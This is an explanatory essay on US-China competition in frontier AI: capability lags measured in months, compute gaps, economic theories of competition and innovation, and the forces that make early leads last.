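# How competition between the United States and China in AI affects innovation, market concentration and safety

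## Who is competing, and how far apart they are

Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, and each government treats leadership in AI as a national interest. The rivalry raises the question of how each country should run its AI industry. For the United States, which is ahead, the question is whether many rival AI companies or a few very large ones would better help it stay ahead of China.

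The case for many companies racing early usually rests on a chain of claims: competition speeds up innovation while a technology is young; whoever leads early stays dominant; the country home to the dominant companies gains a great deal; and haste reduces safety, because a company that expects a rival to overtake it tests less and waits less.

These claims are in tension. If competition speeds up progress, a country that wants the lead should keep many companies in the field. But if early leaders stay dominant, the country will end up with a few giants regardless of what it wants. More companies may also mean faster and less careful development. The argument also assumes that the lead is valuable, but a country can spend heavily or take large risks for an advantage that competitors copy within months.

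So the size of the current lead matters at every step of the argument. American companies could slow down and still come first if they were three years ahead, but not if they were only two months ahead.

### The companies

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Five American companies build such models or come close. OpenAI makes the GPT models and the chatbot ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude, and Google makes Gemini. Elon Musk's xAI, which makes Grok, is now part of his rocket company SpaceX. Meta, the owner of Facebook, released Muse Spark in April 2026, and it scored within a few points of the leaders on an index that the research group Epoch AI maintains. Google and Meta can pay for AI from their advertising revenue, while OpenAI and Anthropic began as startups and had to raise the money.

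China's field is more crowded. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (which makes Kimi), MiniMax and Zhipu AI began as startups, while Alibaba (Qwen) and ByteDance (Doubao) are large internet companies. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Zhipu in Beijing in 2019. It now goes by Z.ai, makes the GLM models, and in January 2026 became the first major Chinese AI developer to list its shares. By mid-July the stock market valued it at $65 billion, on revenue of $105 million the year before, according to *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government. One model from Tencent and two from the phone maker Xiaomi were among the ten most used in early October 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests on to many companies' models, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).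 The Chinese companies also compete with one another on price.

Leading American developers mostly keep their models closed, so customers can use them only through the developer's own service. Many leading Chinese developers publish open-weight models, which means that anyone can download the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and run or adapt the model. As the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, users can strip out the safeguards, and the developer can neither monitor the copies nor withdraw them.

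A model that is free to download can still be expensive to run. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, is too large for an ordinary computer and needs advanced chips in a data centre. Chris McGuire, interviewed for the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), noted that Moonshot charges more for it than OpenAI and Anthropic charge for certain versions of their flagship models. Chinese open-weight models have still spread through American business. A joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and a second committee attributed this to cost, customisation and "near-frontier performance". The chairmen concluded that the United States has no open-weight alternative at the price and performance buyers want.

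### The terms of the policy debate

Compute, the computing capacity used to train and run AI models, comes mostly from specialised chips, and the American company Nvidia is the leading supplier. Export controls are government limits on selling specified technology abroad, and here the term mainly refers to US limits on selling AI chips to China. Despite these controls, about $10 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips have reached Chinese companies and the Chinese military, according to *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), though Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress that the company broke no trade laws. Chinese companies can also use chips remotely without owning them or having them in China, so the US Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access in November 2026.

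The law against monopolisation, harmful mergers and agreements between competitors is called antitrust law in the United States and competition law in most other countries. It matters here because it limits both how far one company can grow by buying its rivals and what rivals may agree among themselves.

### The lag in months

The most informative measure of the capability gap is how long ago an American model first reached the level of today's best Chinese model. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). By that score, every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven months for models up to December 2025.

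For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, received 151.6 points from Epoch AI. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had already passed that level five months earlier, in November 2025, with 153.5. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 followed three days after Kimi K2.6 and scored 158.2. However, the error bars are wide. The range for Kimi K2.6 ran from about 148 to 159 and overlapped with the range for GPT-5.5, so the difference between a lag of five months and one of seven deserves little weight.

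CAISI uses a similar method, borrowed from the scoring of school examinations. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ. The model solves the task with probability

p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that equals one half when ability matches difficulty and approaches one as ability pulls ahead. CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit the record of which models solved which tasks. It then checks when an American model first had the same θ as the Chinese one.

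On 1 May 2026 CAISI (2026) published its result for DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested by then. V4 performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was about eight months older. On CAISI's scale V4 scored 800 points and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had roughly 14 times V4's odds of solving a given task. That is a larger gap than most people would infer from "eight months".

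By the summer the lag was somewhat shorter. CAISI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, from June 2026, matched GPT-5.2, released six months earlier in December 2025. Kimi K3 followed in July. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) calculated a preliminary ECI score that put it between two OpenAI models from February and March, a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. At the end of July, McGuire said that China was managing to stay six to eight months behind.

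The lag also depends on the skill. On hacking tasks, UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were four to seven months behind the closed frontier, while open-weight models from early and mid-2025 were six to ten months behind. The gap has narrowed, but the frontier models used for comparison date from February 2026 or earlier. In April, two American models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had recorded. The institute warned that its figures do not predict whether open-weight models will make the same jumps.

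Early tests suggest that the Chinese model Kimi K3 is behind the best American models in cyber capabilities (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In a second test, the models had to write working attacks for 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. The best American models gained full control in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 did so in none.

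### Why other figures look so different

News reports often describe much smaller gaps. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) appeared the day after Kimi K3 was announced. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, called his report "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Most of the disagreement comes from differences in what people measure.

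The best-known figure for the gap between the top American and Chinese models comes from Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which put it at 2.7% in March 2026 and described the gap as "effectively closed". According to Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1,503 points and ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 scored 2.7% lower, a difference of about 40 points. The scores are similar to chess ratings and come from Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. A 40-point lead means that voters prefer the leader about 56% of the time.

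The percentage means very little because the zero point of a chess-style rating is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would shrink the gap from 2.7% to 1.6% without changing any votes. The gap in the Stanford series has also not closed steadily. In February 2025, DeepSeek's R1 model trailed the American leader by only 0.4%, so the American lead on this measure was wider a year later.

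Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial data company, also measures the gap as a percentage. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that this gap averaged 10% to 15% over the year before, then fell to 9% in May 2026 and 6% in June. In the spring of 2026, two respectable institutions' estimates of the gap therefore differed by a factor of about four or five. The fall in Bloomberg's series is still evidence that Chinese models were gaining, but it doesn't show how many months behind they were.

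A gap in test scores also shrinks when the tests become too easy. In CAISI's comparison, DeepSeek V4 and GPT-5.5 both solved 96% of the problems from a Princeton mathematics contest. But on PortBench, where models rewrite a working program in another programming language, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and DeepSeek V4 scored 44%.

PortBench also differs from the mathematics contest in that CAISI built it and has never published it. Public test questions can end up in a model's training data, and developers can practise on public tests and choose which results to announce. V4 looked about two months behind on the tests DeepSeek selected, but eight months behind on CAISI's suite, which CAISI fixed before it saw any results. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI measured it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Moonshot announced results for Kimi K3 on 35 tests, of which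 24 concerned either images or multi-step work with software tools. scaling01 noticed that none covered hacking, biology, chemistry or serious mathematics. When Epoch AI ran its own hard mathematics test, Kimi K3 scored below an American model seven months older.

CAISI is part of one of the two competing governments, and it gives equal weight to each broad field, which is only one of many possible choices. UK AISI concedes that its setup probably underrates open-weight models slightly, since it made no special effort to get the best out of them. But the British and American testers, Epoch AI and an independent blogger all put the gap in roughly the same range. The much smaller figures come from popularity votes, rankings that lean towards everyday tasks, and the developers. Those figures can still be useful to some buyers. A company that wants a cheap model for building web pages should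 care more about Arena than about PortBench, and Kimi K3 beat every American model in Arena's test of that skill.

Comparisons of public models miss the systems that companies have not released. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it, and even then only selected organisations could use it. In July, scaling01 suspected that American companies were holding back their best models because the legal position on releasing them was unclear, and that Kimi K3 had caught up with a generation of models they had already surpassed. This is plausible but hard to check, and Chinese companies have unreleased models too.

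All the lags above look backwards, to the date when the Americans were where the Chinese are now. A lag can also look forwards, to when the Chinese will reach the present American level. For Mythos Preview, scaling01 projected a forward lag of about nine months from the trends of Moonshot and Z.ai, and 11 months from the trend of Chinese models as a whole. Both are longer than the backward-looking lag for Kimi K3. When the leader has just made a large jump, the backward-looking lag makes the follower seem closer than the forward-looking one does.

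### The autumn of 2026

The latest reports differ on whether China is catching up or falling behind. In October, Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at about 3%, its lowest ever, after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash. China Daily, a Chinese state-owned newspaper, reported this figure along with an estimate from Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University that China is two to three months behind. On 27 November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned that the lag could grow to as much as nine months. The article gives three causes: export controls, the immaturity of China's own chips and software, and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one).

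These two figures do not really conflict. Three percent is a score on a set of tests in October, and nine months is a forecast of what might happen to Chinese developers if they can no longer get chips and American model outputs. Neither is a new measurement of the lag. The last good measurements, from July, support a lag of roughly four to eight months across broad tests, though it is shorter in some kinds of everyday coding and longer in the hardest hacking tasks. Companies in both countries have released newer models since, so the true figure in December 2026 could be somewhat outside that range, but a lag of years or a Chinese lead would be surprising.

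### The gap in compute

The American advantage looks larger in compute, and Chinese experts acknowledge that China is weaker there. Tang Jie, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University, told China Daily that China still has to catch up in high-end chips. Yu Xiaohui, a former president of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, said that the country has built a lot of computing capacity but cannot yet use all of it smoothly. Chinese AI chips often run on different software systems, so developers lose time adapting their models to each.

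National totals also favour the United States, though they measure compute only indirectly. According to Caixin Global's summary, the Stanford index counts 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country. It puts American private investment in AI in 2025 at $285.9 billion, 23 times China's. That comparison excludes Chinese government funds, which invested an estimated $184 billion between 2000 and 2023. Chinese developers also use compute abroad. The White House says that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand, and McGuire concludes from this that China is becoming more reliant on American technology as it keeps pace.

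The capability gap is much smaller than the compute gap. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train Grok 4, which came out in July 2025 and scored 147 on Epoch AI's capability index. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking came out four months later and scored 145, with an estimated 4 × 10²⁴ operations, about a hundredth as many. Epoch AI labels the Grok figure speculative, and xAI may have used its compute inefficiently. Even so, a follower evidently needs much less compute to reach a given level than the leader used to get there first.

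Compute matters more once a model exists, because running each copy takes chips, and so does each experiment on the next model. scaling01 imagines an all-out conflict in which one country has a million of Nvidia's latest chips and the other has only older, slower ones. Even if their models were equally good, the first country could run many more copies, and run them faster.

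## How competition between companies speeds up or slows down innovation

Economists have disagreed since the 1940s about whether competition makes companies more inventive. An American government that wants to stay ahead of China has a reason to block mergers between OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other AI companies if competition increases innovation, and a reason to allow them if large companies invent more.

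### Schumpeter and Arrow

The economist Joseph Schumpeter made the case for large companies in 1942. Research costs money long before it earns any, and a company recovers that money only if it can charge more than its production costs for a while afterwards. If rivals copy an invention at once and push the price down to cost, the inventor earns nothing extra and has no reason to invent. Schumpeter also thought that big companies could better afford research. *Competition and Innovation* (Shapiro, 2012) quotes him tracing the most conspicuous progress "precisely to the doors of the large concerns". He valued temporary market power and did not favor entrenched monopolies. *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation* (Griffith and Van Reenen, 2021) names the investor Peter Thiel among the people in business who still hold Schumpeter's view.

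Twenty years later Kenneth Arrow (1962), in *Allocation of Resources for Invention*, pointed out that a monopolist gains less from an invention than an outsider would, because it already earns monopoly profits. Suppose a monopolist earns $60 million a year, and a much cheaper production process would raise that to $100 million. The monopolist would gain only $40 million a year from inventing the process. An outside inventor who licenses it to a competitive industry can collect the full $100 million in royalties. If the research costs the equivalent of $50 million a year, only the outsider will do it. Economists call this the replacement effect, because the monopolist's new profits partly replace its old ones. The outsider also gains more from a small cost saving, since the saving applies to every unit sold and a competitive industry sells more units than a monopoly.

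Arrow assumed that the inventor can collect those royalties, and he conceded that a monopolist may be better at keeping the rewards of its inventions. He also assumed that the monopolist was protected from new competitors. He considered a company closer to competition than to monopoly if its lead was temporary and others could overtake it with their own inventions. The leading AI developers look much more like that kind of company than like protected monopolists.

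The result can reverse when a newcomer threatens the monopolist. Say a monopoly is worth $100 million a year, but two competing companies would earn only $35 million each. A newcomer would pay up to $35 million a year for the patent that lets it enter the market, while the monopolist would pay up to $65 million a year to keep it out. Gilbert, who developed this argument with David Newbery, stresses in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (2006) that it holds only if the highest spender is almost certain to win and the patent blocks every other way into the market. Neither condition holds in AI, where several companies have reached similar abilities within months of one another.

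A good chatbot can take users away from Google's search engine, so on Arrow's reasoning Google had less to gain from building one than OpenAI, which had no search business. But once OpenAI was going to build one anyway, Google stood to lose those users whether or not it built its own. The replacement effect discourages a company from making an invention only while it can expect that nobody else will make it.

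Shapiro argues that a company innovates when a better product would win or protect profitable sales and the company can keep enough of the gain before others copy it. These two conditions make Arrow's and Schumpeter's positions easier to reconcile. Arrow's monopolist doesn't meet the first because its sales are already safe, while Schumpeter's perfectly competitive firm doesn't meet the second because rivals copy it too soon.

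### A race for one prize

Neither argument deals with how many companies are trying. The simplest way to include that is to let *n* companies race for the same invention, each with the same chance λ of succeeding in any year. The average wait for the first success is then

expected wait = 1/(nλ)

One company with a chance of 0.1 a year takes ten years on average, and five such companies take two.

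In Loury's model (*Market Structure and Innovation*, 1979), each company chooses how much to spend on research and pays in advance. Spending more raises λ, the company's chance of making the invention per unit of time. When a company has more rivals, it is less likely to win, so it spends less. But the combined rate for all n companies, nλ, still rises, and the invention arrives sooner.

When five companies compete to make the same discovery, they duplicate research that society needs only once. In Loury's model, too many companies enter the race, and each spends more than is best for society because it ignores how its own effort reduces its rivals' chances.

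*Market Structure and Innovation* (Lee and Wilde, 1980) changes one assumption, so that companies pay for research as they go and stop when one of them wins, rather than committing all the money in advance. A rival's success then ends a company's spending as well as its chance of winning, so rivalry reduces the expected cost along with the expected prize. Under this assumption, each company spends at a faster rate when it has more rivals. AI developers pay in both ways, since they commit money to chips and data centres in advance but pay for staff and electricity as they go. We therefore can't tell from the theory whether one more rival makes Anthropic or Google spend more, but in both versions the first success comes sooner when more companies compete.

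This conclusion assumes that the companies succeed or fail independently. If five developers all try the same idea and it doesn't work, the country has had roughly one attempt. Arrow thought variety was most valuable early on, when nobody can tell which line of research is best, and that the weaker lines should be dropped as evidence comes in. He also noted that each step should draw on everything learned so far, but rival companies keep their results from one another. Ten companies are worth more than one with ten times the budget only if the ten try different approaches, or if the single company would not try several.

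### Neck-and-neck firms and laggards

AI companies release one model after another and can overtake each other repeatedly, so a race for a single prize describes their competition poorly. *Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) instead presents an economic model of repeated competition, and is the best-known attempt to combine Schumpeter's effect with Arrow's.

Two firms share each industry, and each innovation takes a firm one step up a technological ladder. The firms are never more than one step apart, because when a leader advances, the follower automatically learns the leader's previous technology. A leader therefore gains nothing from more research and does none.

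The leader earns a profit of π₁ and the laggard earns nothing. Firms that are neck and neck each earn (1 − Δ)π₁, where Δ measures competition. They collude fully and split the leader's profit at Δ = 0.5, and a price war leaves them with nothing at Δ = 1. Research that succeeds at a rate *n* costs n²/2. A laggard also catches up by copying for free, at a rate *h*.

Each firm raises its effort until a little more would cost as much as it is worth. Ignoring the discounting of future profits, this gives the effort of each neck-and-neck firm, n₀, and of a laggard, n₋₁:

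n₀ = √(h² + 2Δπ₁) − h

n₋₁ = √(h² + n₀² + 2π₁) − h − n₀

More competition leads firms that are level with each other to put more effort into innovation. It cuts their profits but not a leader's, so they gain more by pulling ahead. Aghion and colleagues call this the escape-competition effect. A firm that is behind puts in less effort, because catching up would earn it only the reduced profits of a level firm, and its rival would then try harder to pull ahead again. This is called the Schumpeterian effect.

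The total also depends on how often the firms are level. Over a long period, an industry must leave each state as often as it enters it. If μ is the share of time in which one firm is ahead, then μ(n₋₁ + h) = 2(1 − μ)n₀, and the industry's total rate of innovation is

I = 4n₀(n₋₁ + h) / (2n₀ + n₋₁ + h)

Half of these innovations are laggards catching up, so the best technology in the industry advances at half the rate *I*.

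Take a copying rate of 0.3 and a leader's profit of 0.5, which in this model means that each innovation doubles what a worker can produce. At the lowest level of competition, n₀ = √(0.09 + 0.5) − 0.3 = 0.468. The laggard's effort is √(0.09 + 0.219 + 1) − 0.3 − 0.468 = 0.376, and the total comes to 0.785. The same steps give the other two rows:

| Competition (Δ) | Effort of each neck-and-neck firm (n₀) | Effort of a laggard (n₋₁) | Time with one firm ahead | Total innovation (I) |
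|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.468 | 0.376 | 58% | 0.785 |
| 0.75 | 0.617 | 0.296 | 67% | 0.804 |
| 1 | 0.744 | 0.238 | 73% | 0.790 |

Innovation rises with competition until Δ, the measure of competition, reaches about 0.725, and then falls, forming an upside-down U. When competition is weak, firms with equally advanced technology have little reason to innovate, so they stay level for much of the time. More competition increases innovation most in this situation. When competition is fierce, one firm soon pulls ahead, and for most of the time the industry has a laggard that is discouraged from innovating to catch up.

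In this example, competition has a large effect on which firms innovate but little effect on total innovation, so the hump is very low. From the top row to the bottom, the neck-and-neck firms raise their effort by 59% and the laggard cuts its effort by 37%, yet total innovation never varies by more than 3%.

Changing the copying rate has a larger effect. With the leader's profit still at 0.5, the upside-down U appears only for copying rates between about 0.14 and 0.47. If copying is slower than that, one firm is ahead so much of the time that more competition always reduces innovation. If copying is faster, laggards soon catch up, and more competition always increases innovation. At a copying rate of 0.6, for example, total innovation rises from 0.752 under full collusion to 0.888 under a price war.

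### Evidence from British and American patents

Aghion and colleagues tested their theory on 311 companies listed on the London Stock Exchange, in 17 industries, from 1973 to 1994. They counted the companies' US patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited often, and averaged them by industry and year, which produced 354 observations. They measured competition as one minus the industry's average profit margin. A value of 0.95 means that companies keep an average of about 5% of their sales revenue after costs, including the cost of capital.

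Patents increased with competition until the competition measure reached about 0.95, close to the median, and then decreased. The fitted curve is much steeper than the one in the worked example. It implies that an industry with a 10% margin produces about 64% as many weighted patents as an industry at the peak, and that an industry with no margin produces about 56% as many.

Causation could also run the other way, since a company with a successful invention gains market power, which makes its industry look less competitive. To address this, Aghion and colleagues used changes in competition caused by government policy: the privatisations under Margaret Thatcher, the European single market, and the remedies that Britain's Monopolies and Mergers Commission imposed on industries such as brewing and telecoms. These policies had little obvious connection with how inventive an industry was, and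 the curve kept its shape. The data also supported two further predictions, that technological gaps between firms would be wider in more competitive industries and that the curve would be steeper where those gaps were smaller. When innovation was measured by research spending instead of patents, the curve had a similar shape, but the sample was much smaller and the result was not statistically significant.

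Hashmi (2013), in *Competition and Innovation*, looked for the same curve among publicly traded manufacturers in the United States and did not find it. He used changes in exchange rates, which affect how strongly foreign companies can compete, and found that innovation fell slightly as competition increased. He attributes the different result to American manufacturers being further apart technologically than British ones, and he found support for this in the data. This explanation is consistent with the formulas, in which the rising part of the curve can disappear when companies catch up slowly. Hashmi acknowledges, however, that the results may differ because the two studies used different data and samples.

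A recent reanalysis supports the British result, with reservations. The original study fitted a quadratic curve, which cannot rise and then level off, so the statistician Andrew Gelman (2025), in *Reconsidering of “Competition and Innovation”*, fitted two slopes joined by a bend to the same data and estimated the direction of each. He put the probability of a rise followed by a fall at over 99%. That figure assumes that the curve has the same shape in every industry, and many industries have too few observations to estimate their shapes separately. Gelman also doubts that patents are a good measure of innovation, or profit margins a good measure of competition.

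Griffith and Van Reenen reviewed the studies that followed. Work on South Africa, Switzerland, the Netherlands and France supports the upside-down U, while work on Sweden and Japan casts doubt on it, and a Spanish study found that innovation simply rose with competition. They conclude that the relationship "has held up reasonably well" and that, on average, competition encourages innovation more than it discourages it. They also warn against using the downward part of the curve to excuse monopolies, because that part covers a smaller range than older theories suggested. Griffith co-wrote the 2005 paper, so she is not a neutral judge of it, but the review does include the contrary results.

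The evidence thus favours competition on average, but only modestly, and it comes mostly from manufacturing several decades ago.

### Which AI developers are neck and neck?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the clearest case of neck-and-neck rivals, with Meta close behind. Customers can move between these companies fairly easily, for example through OpenRouter, so a company that pulls ahead can win a lot of business from those that stand still. The escape-competition effect should be strong under these conditions.

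Chinese developers lag behind American ones, but DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot are within a few months of one another. A developer such as Moonshot may therefore have a strong incentive to pull ahead of DeepSeek and a weaker one to catch up with OpenAI.

That second incentive is probably stronger than in the formulas, where a laggard earns nothing. Chinese developers earn money from models that are behind the frontier, and Kimi K3 is not cheap. Investors also valued Z.ai at about 600 times its previous year's revenue, so they were paying almost entirely for expected future success.

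Other theories disagree about how laggards behave. Gilbert describes races in which experience guarantees success, so a follower that falls far enough behind gives up. In other races, discovery is partly luck and the leader relies on what it already knows, so the follower spends more than the leader and catches up. The Spanish study adds that a weak company may innovate to avoid bankruptcy. The Chinese developers have not given up, which counts against the most pessimistic theories, though government support may be part of the reason they have kept going.

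Copying may matter most. AI followers can train on a stronger model's outputs, study models whose weights are public, and reach a given level with much less compute than the leader needed. If this amounts to a high copying rate, the formulas imply that more competition increases innovation. But too much copying reduces it. Under a price war, with a leader's profit of 0.5, total innovation rises from 0.79 at a copying rate of 0.3 to 0.93 at a rate of 1, then falls to 0.76 at a rate of 2 because a lead ends too soon to be worth much effort.

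A crackdown on distillation could slow the industry down or speed it up, depending on how much copying there is now. That amount is hard to establish because outsiders cannot easily tell what a Chinese developer copied from what it worked out itself.

AI is just as hard to place on the British scale of competition. A young company that spends heavily on growth can have a negative profit margin, which would put it beyond perfect competition on that scale even if it had only two serious rivals. The peak at 0.95 is therefore not a suitable target for the AI industry.

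A company's size also matters more for some innovations than for others. A developer that halves the cost of answering a question saves money on every question it receives, so the owner of a popular chatbot gains more than a small rival would. Gilbert finds moderate support for this in studies of production methods. For new products, he finds little evidence that concentration promotes innovation and some evidence that competition does. A more capable frontier model is closer to a new product, while a cheaper way of running it is a new production method.

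### Can a foreign rival replace a domestic one?

If competition encourages innovation, it can come from foreign companies as well as domestic ones. Aghion and colleagues measured competition by profit margins rather than market shares, partly because many British firms sold abroad and figures for concentration within Britain could have been "extremely misleading". Griffith and Van Reenen summarise their earlier work with Richard Blundell, which found that British industries produced more innovations after they became less concentrated or more open to imports. A company that dominated American AI might therefore still work hard to innovate if its customers could switch to DeepSeek or Kimi, and many American businesses already use Chinese models.

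The pressure would be uneven, however. A Chinese developer that is six months behind can threaten an American company's sales of cheap, everyday services. It has less to offer customers who need the most capable model, so the American company would have no close rival for their business. Griffith and Van Reenen cite research showing that the effect of foreign entrants on domestic companies depends on the technological distance between them. Foreign competition also works only while customers are allowed to buy the foreign product. A government that kept Chinese models out for security reasons would remove a competitor that was supposed to put pressure on its own leading company.

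In a national race, mergers between a country's companies can reduce its chance of being first. Suppose five American and five Chinese companies are equally likely to make the next breakthrough. The chance that an American company makes it first is five in ten. If the five American companies merge into one that is no more likely to succeed than any of them was alone, the chance falls to one in six. If the merged company keeps all five teams working on separate ideas, the chance stays at five in ten, and it could rise if the teams learn from one another. Which outcome is more realistic depends on whether a large company tolerates competing lines of research. Chinese competition might push the merged company to work harder, but if the aim is for America to be first, a Chinese success does not make up for a lost American attempt.

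### What the models leave out

The formulas treat the number of firms as fixed, but in AI the cost of entry may determine it. Suppose customers pay frontier developers a total of $90 billion a year more than it costs to run the models, and each developer must spend $30 billion a year building new ones. That is enough to cover the costs of three developers, but not four. If a third competitor also drives prices down, there may be room for only two. Gilbert explains this using the work of economist John Sutton, who showed that large unrecoverable costs set a minimum level of concentration. A government that wants ten frontier developers may therefore find that the market can support only three or four. It can still ask whether two of those should merge, because the minimum may be well below the industry's actual concentration.

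Schumpeter's point about funding has also become weaker. Google and Meta can fund AI research from their own profits, but OpenAI and Anthropic reached the frontier with money from investors. Shapiro argues more generally that venture capital and modern financial markets have made a company's own profits less important for research. This holds only as long as investors are willing to keep funding it.

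The formulas also leave out governments. They assume that a company that has fallen behind compares the cost of research with the profit from catching up, so a government that pays part of the cost can give it more reason to keep trying. China's government funds have invested heavily in AI, and a Chinese developer may continue where one without that support would stop. Arrow thought public money was necessary in any case, because research is risky and much of its value goes to people who don't pay for it. He expected private companies to neglect basic research most of all.

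None of these models includes safety. In them, a company chooses only how much to spend, and an invention is always better when it comes sooner. In practice, an AI developer can also go faster by testing less, and the pressure that makes neck-and-neck companies innovate also gives them a reason to test less.

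## How an early lead could become lasting dominance, and what erodes it

Companies and governments have more reason to race early if today's leader will be hard to overtake later. The short history of large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, offers mixed evidence on whether early leads last. In September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was clearly ahead of every other model. Fourteen months later, 16 developers had passed the original GPT-4 on a popular ranking, as Korinek and Vipra (2024) report in *Concentrating Intelligence*. OpenAI had lost most of its technical lead by then, but it was still well ahead in users and revenue.

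### What a lead has to earn

Training a frontier model costs a great deal before any customer pays, while answering each request afterwards costs little by comparison. A company with more customers can therefore spread the training cost more thinly. If training costs $1 billion, a company with 10 million customers needs $100 from each to cover it, while one with 100 million needs only $10. The same model can also edit text, check code and plan holidays, so one training run serves many markets.

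These economies of scale favour the company with the most customers, which may not be the one that started first. They also matter more as training gets more expensive. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that the computing used to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 cost $130 million, and a finding that spending on frontier models had roughly tripled every year. At that rate, the cost would reach about $1.2 billion after two more years.

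Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and earns $100 million a month, after running costs, until a rival matches it. It breaks even after ten months. If the rival arrives after four, the company has earned $400 million and is $600 million short. Whether it recovers the rest depends on how many customers stay and how much it can still charge them:

| Customers who leave each month once the rival arrives | Final result if the margin per customer holds | Final result if the margin halves |
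|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1,300 million profit | $350 million profit |
| 10% | $300 million profit | $150 million loss |
| 20% | $200 million loss | $400 million loss |

Even these results are optimistic, since they rest on the assumption that the company can keep selling the old model indefinitely. In practice it would soon have to pay for a new one.

In 2024, the leading models were so similar that prices barely covered the cost of running them, according to many observers whom Korinek and Vipra cite. OpenAI had cut the cost of a given amount of output by 92% in less than 20 months. When customers see little difference between products, sellers undercut each other until the price falls to the running cost, leaving nothing to pay for training.

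Companies keep paying for short leads partly because they expect most of their rivals to drop out. Online platforms lost money heavily for years in the early 2000s before one or a few survivors in each market began to earn monopoly profits. The same could happen in AI if training costs grow faster than the market, because the market could then support fewer and fewer developers. Korinek and Vipra leave open which will grow faster. If companies have to outlast their rivals, being able to lose money for longer may matter more than being four months ahead, which would favour Google and Meta over younger companies.

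### What makes customers stay

In 1989 the economist W. Brian Arthur showed how a small early lead can settle a market permanently. In his model, two products compete for customers who arrive one at a time in random order. Half of them prefer product A and half prefer B, but everyone also gains something from each earlier customer who made the same choice, for example because a popular product has more add-ons. Take a customer who values B at *b* and A at only *a*, and for whom each existing user of a product adds *r* to its value. That customer will still choose A once

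n_A − n_B > (b − a) / r

where n_A and n_B are the numbers of existing users. Suppose that everyone gives up their own preference once the other product is ten users ahead. The difference in users goes up and down at random until it reaches ten in one direction. After that every newcomer makes the same choice, and the market has tipped. If the products start level, each has an even chance of winning. A product that starts four users ahead wins with a probability of (10 + 4)/20, or 70%, even if it is the worse product.

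A four-user lead matters more when customers care more about what others use. If customers give up their own preference once the other product is five users ahead, the leader's chance of dominating the market rises to 90%, but if it takes a gap of 100, the chance is only 52%. If customers don't care what others use (*r* = 0), they never give up their preference, and each product ends up with about half the market.

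AI models seem to have a small *r*. Korinek and Vipra point out that a ChatGPT user gains little when somebody else signs up. Conversations with users provide some training data, but they are not the main source of improvement. The economist Joshua Gans, whose work they cite, found that learning from data can even favour the trailing company, if each additional batch of data improves a model much less than the one before.

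Arthur's mechanism fits the chip market better. Nvidia had an estimated 98% of the market for data-centre graphics chips in early 2024. Developers have written a great deal of AI software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and each new program gives other developers another reason to buy Nvidia's chips.

Early developers have an advantage in collecting text. Many websites now block the programs that gather training data, and one survey found that 79% of American news sites blocked OpenAI's. A company that copied those sites before 2023 still has the text, while a newcomer has to pay for it or do without. Developers can partly make up for missing text by having models generate training data, which takes computing power.

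Companies that already had customers for other products have an advantage in distributing AI. Google has added its models to Gmail and Google Docs, and Microsoft has added AI to Office. Its existing users help Google keep a lead, but they would help just as much if Google were trying to overtake OpenAI.

User inertia is probably the strongest of these forces. Korinek and Vipra think it makes it "vastly more difficult" for competitors to attract a leader's users. Flat monthly subscriptions add to the inertia, because subscribing to a second chatbot means paying a second full fee. Businesses that pay by use can switch more cheaply, particularly through OpenRouter, a service that offers models from many companies.

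Computing capacity also attracts skilled researchers, who want to work where they can run large experiments and learn from good colleagues. Newcomers therefore have to pay a premium to hire them away. Well-funded companies can pay it, but it makes entering the market more expensive.

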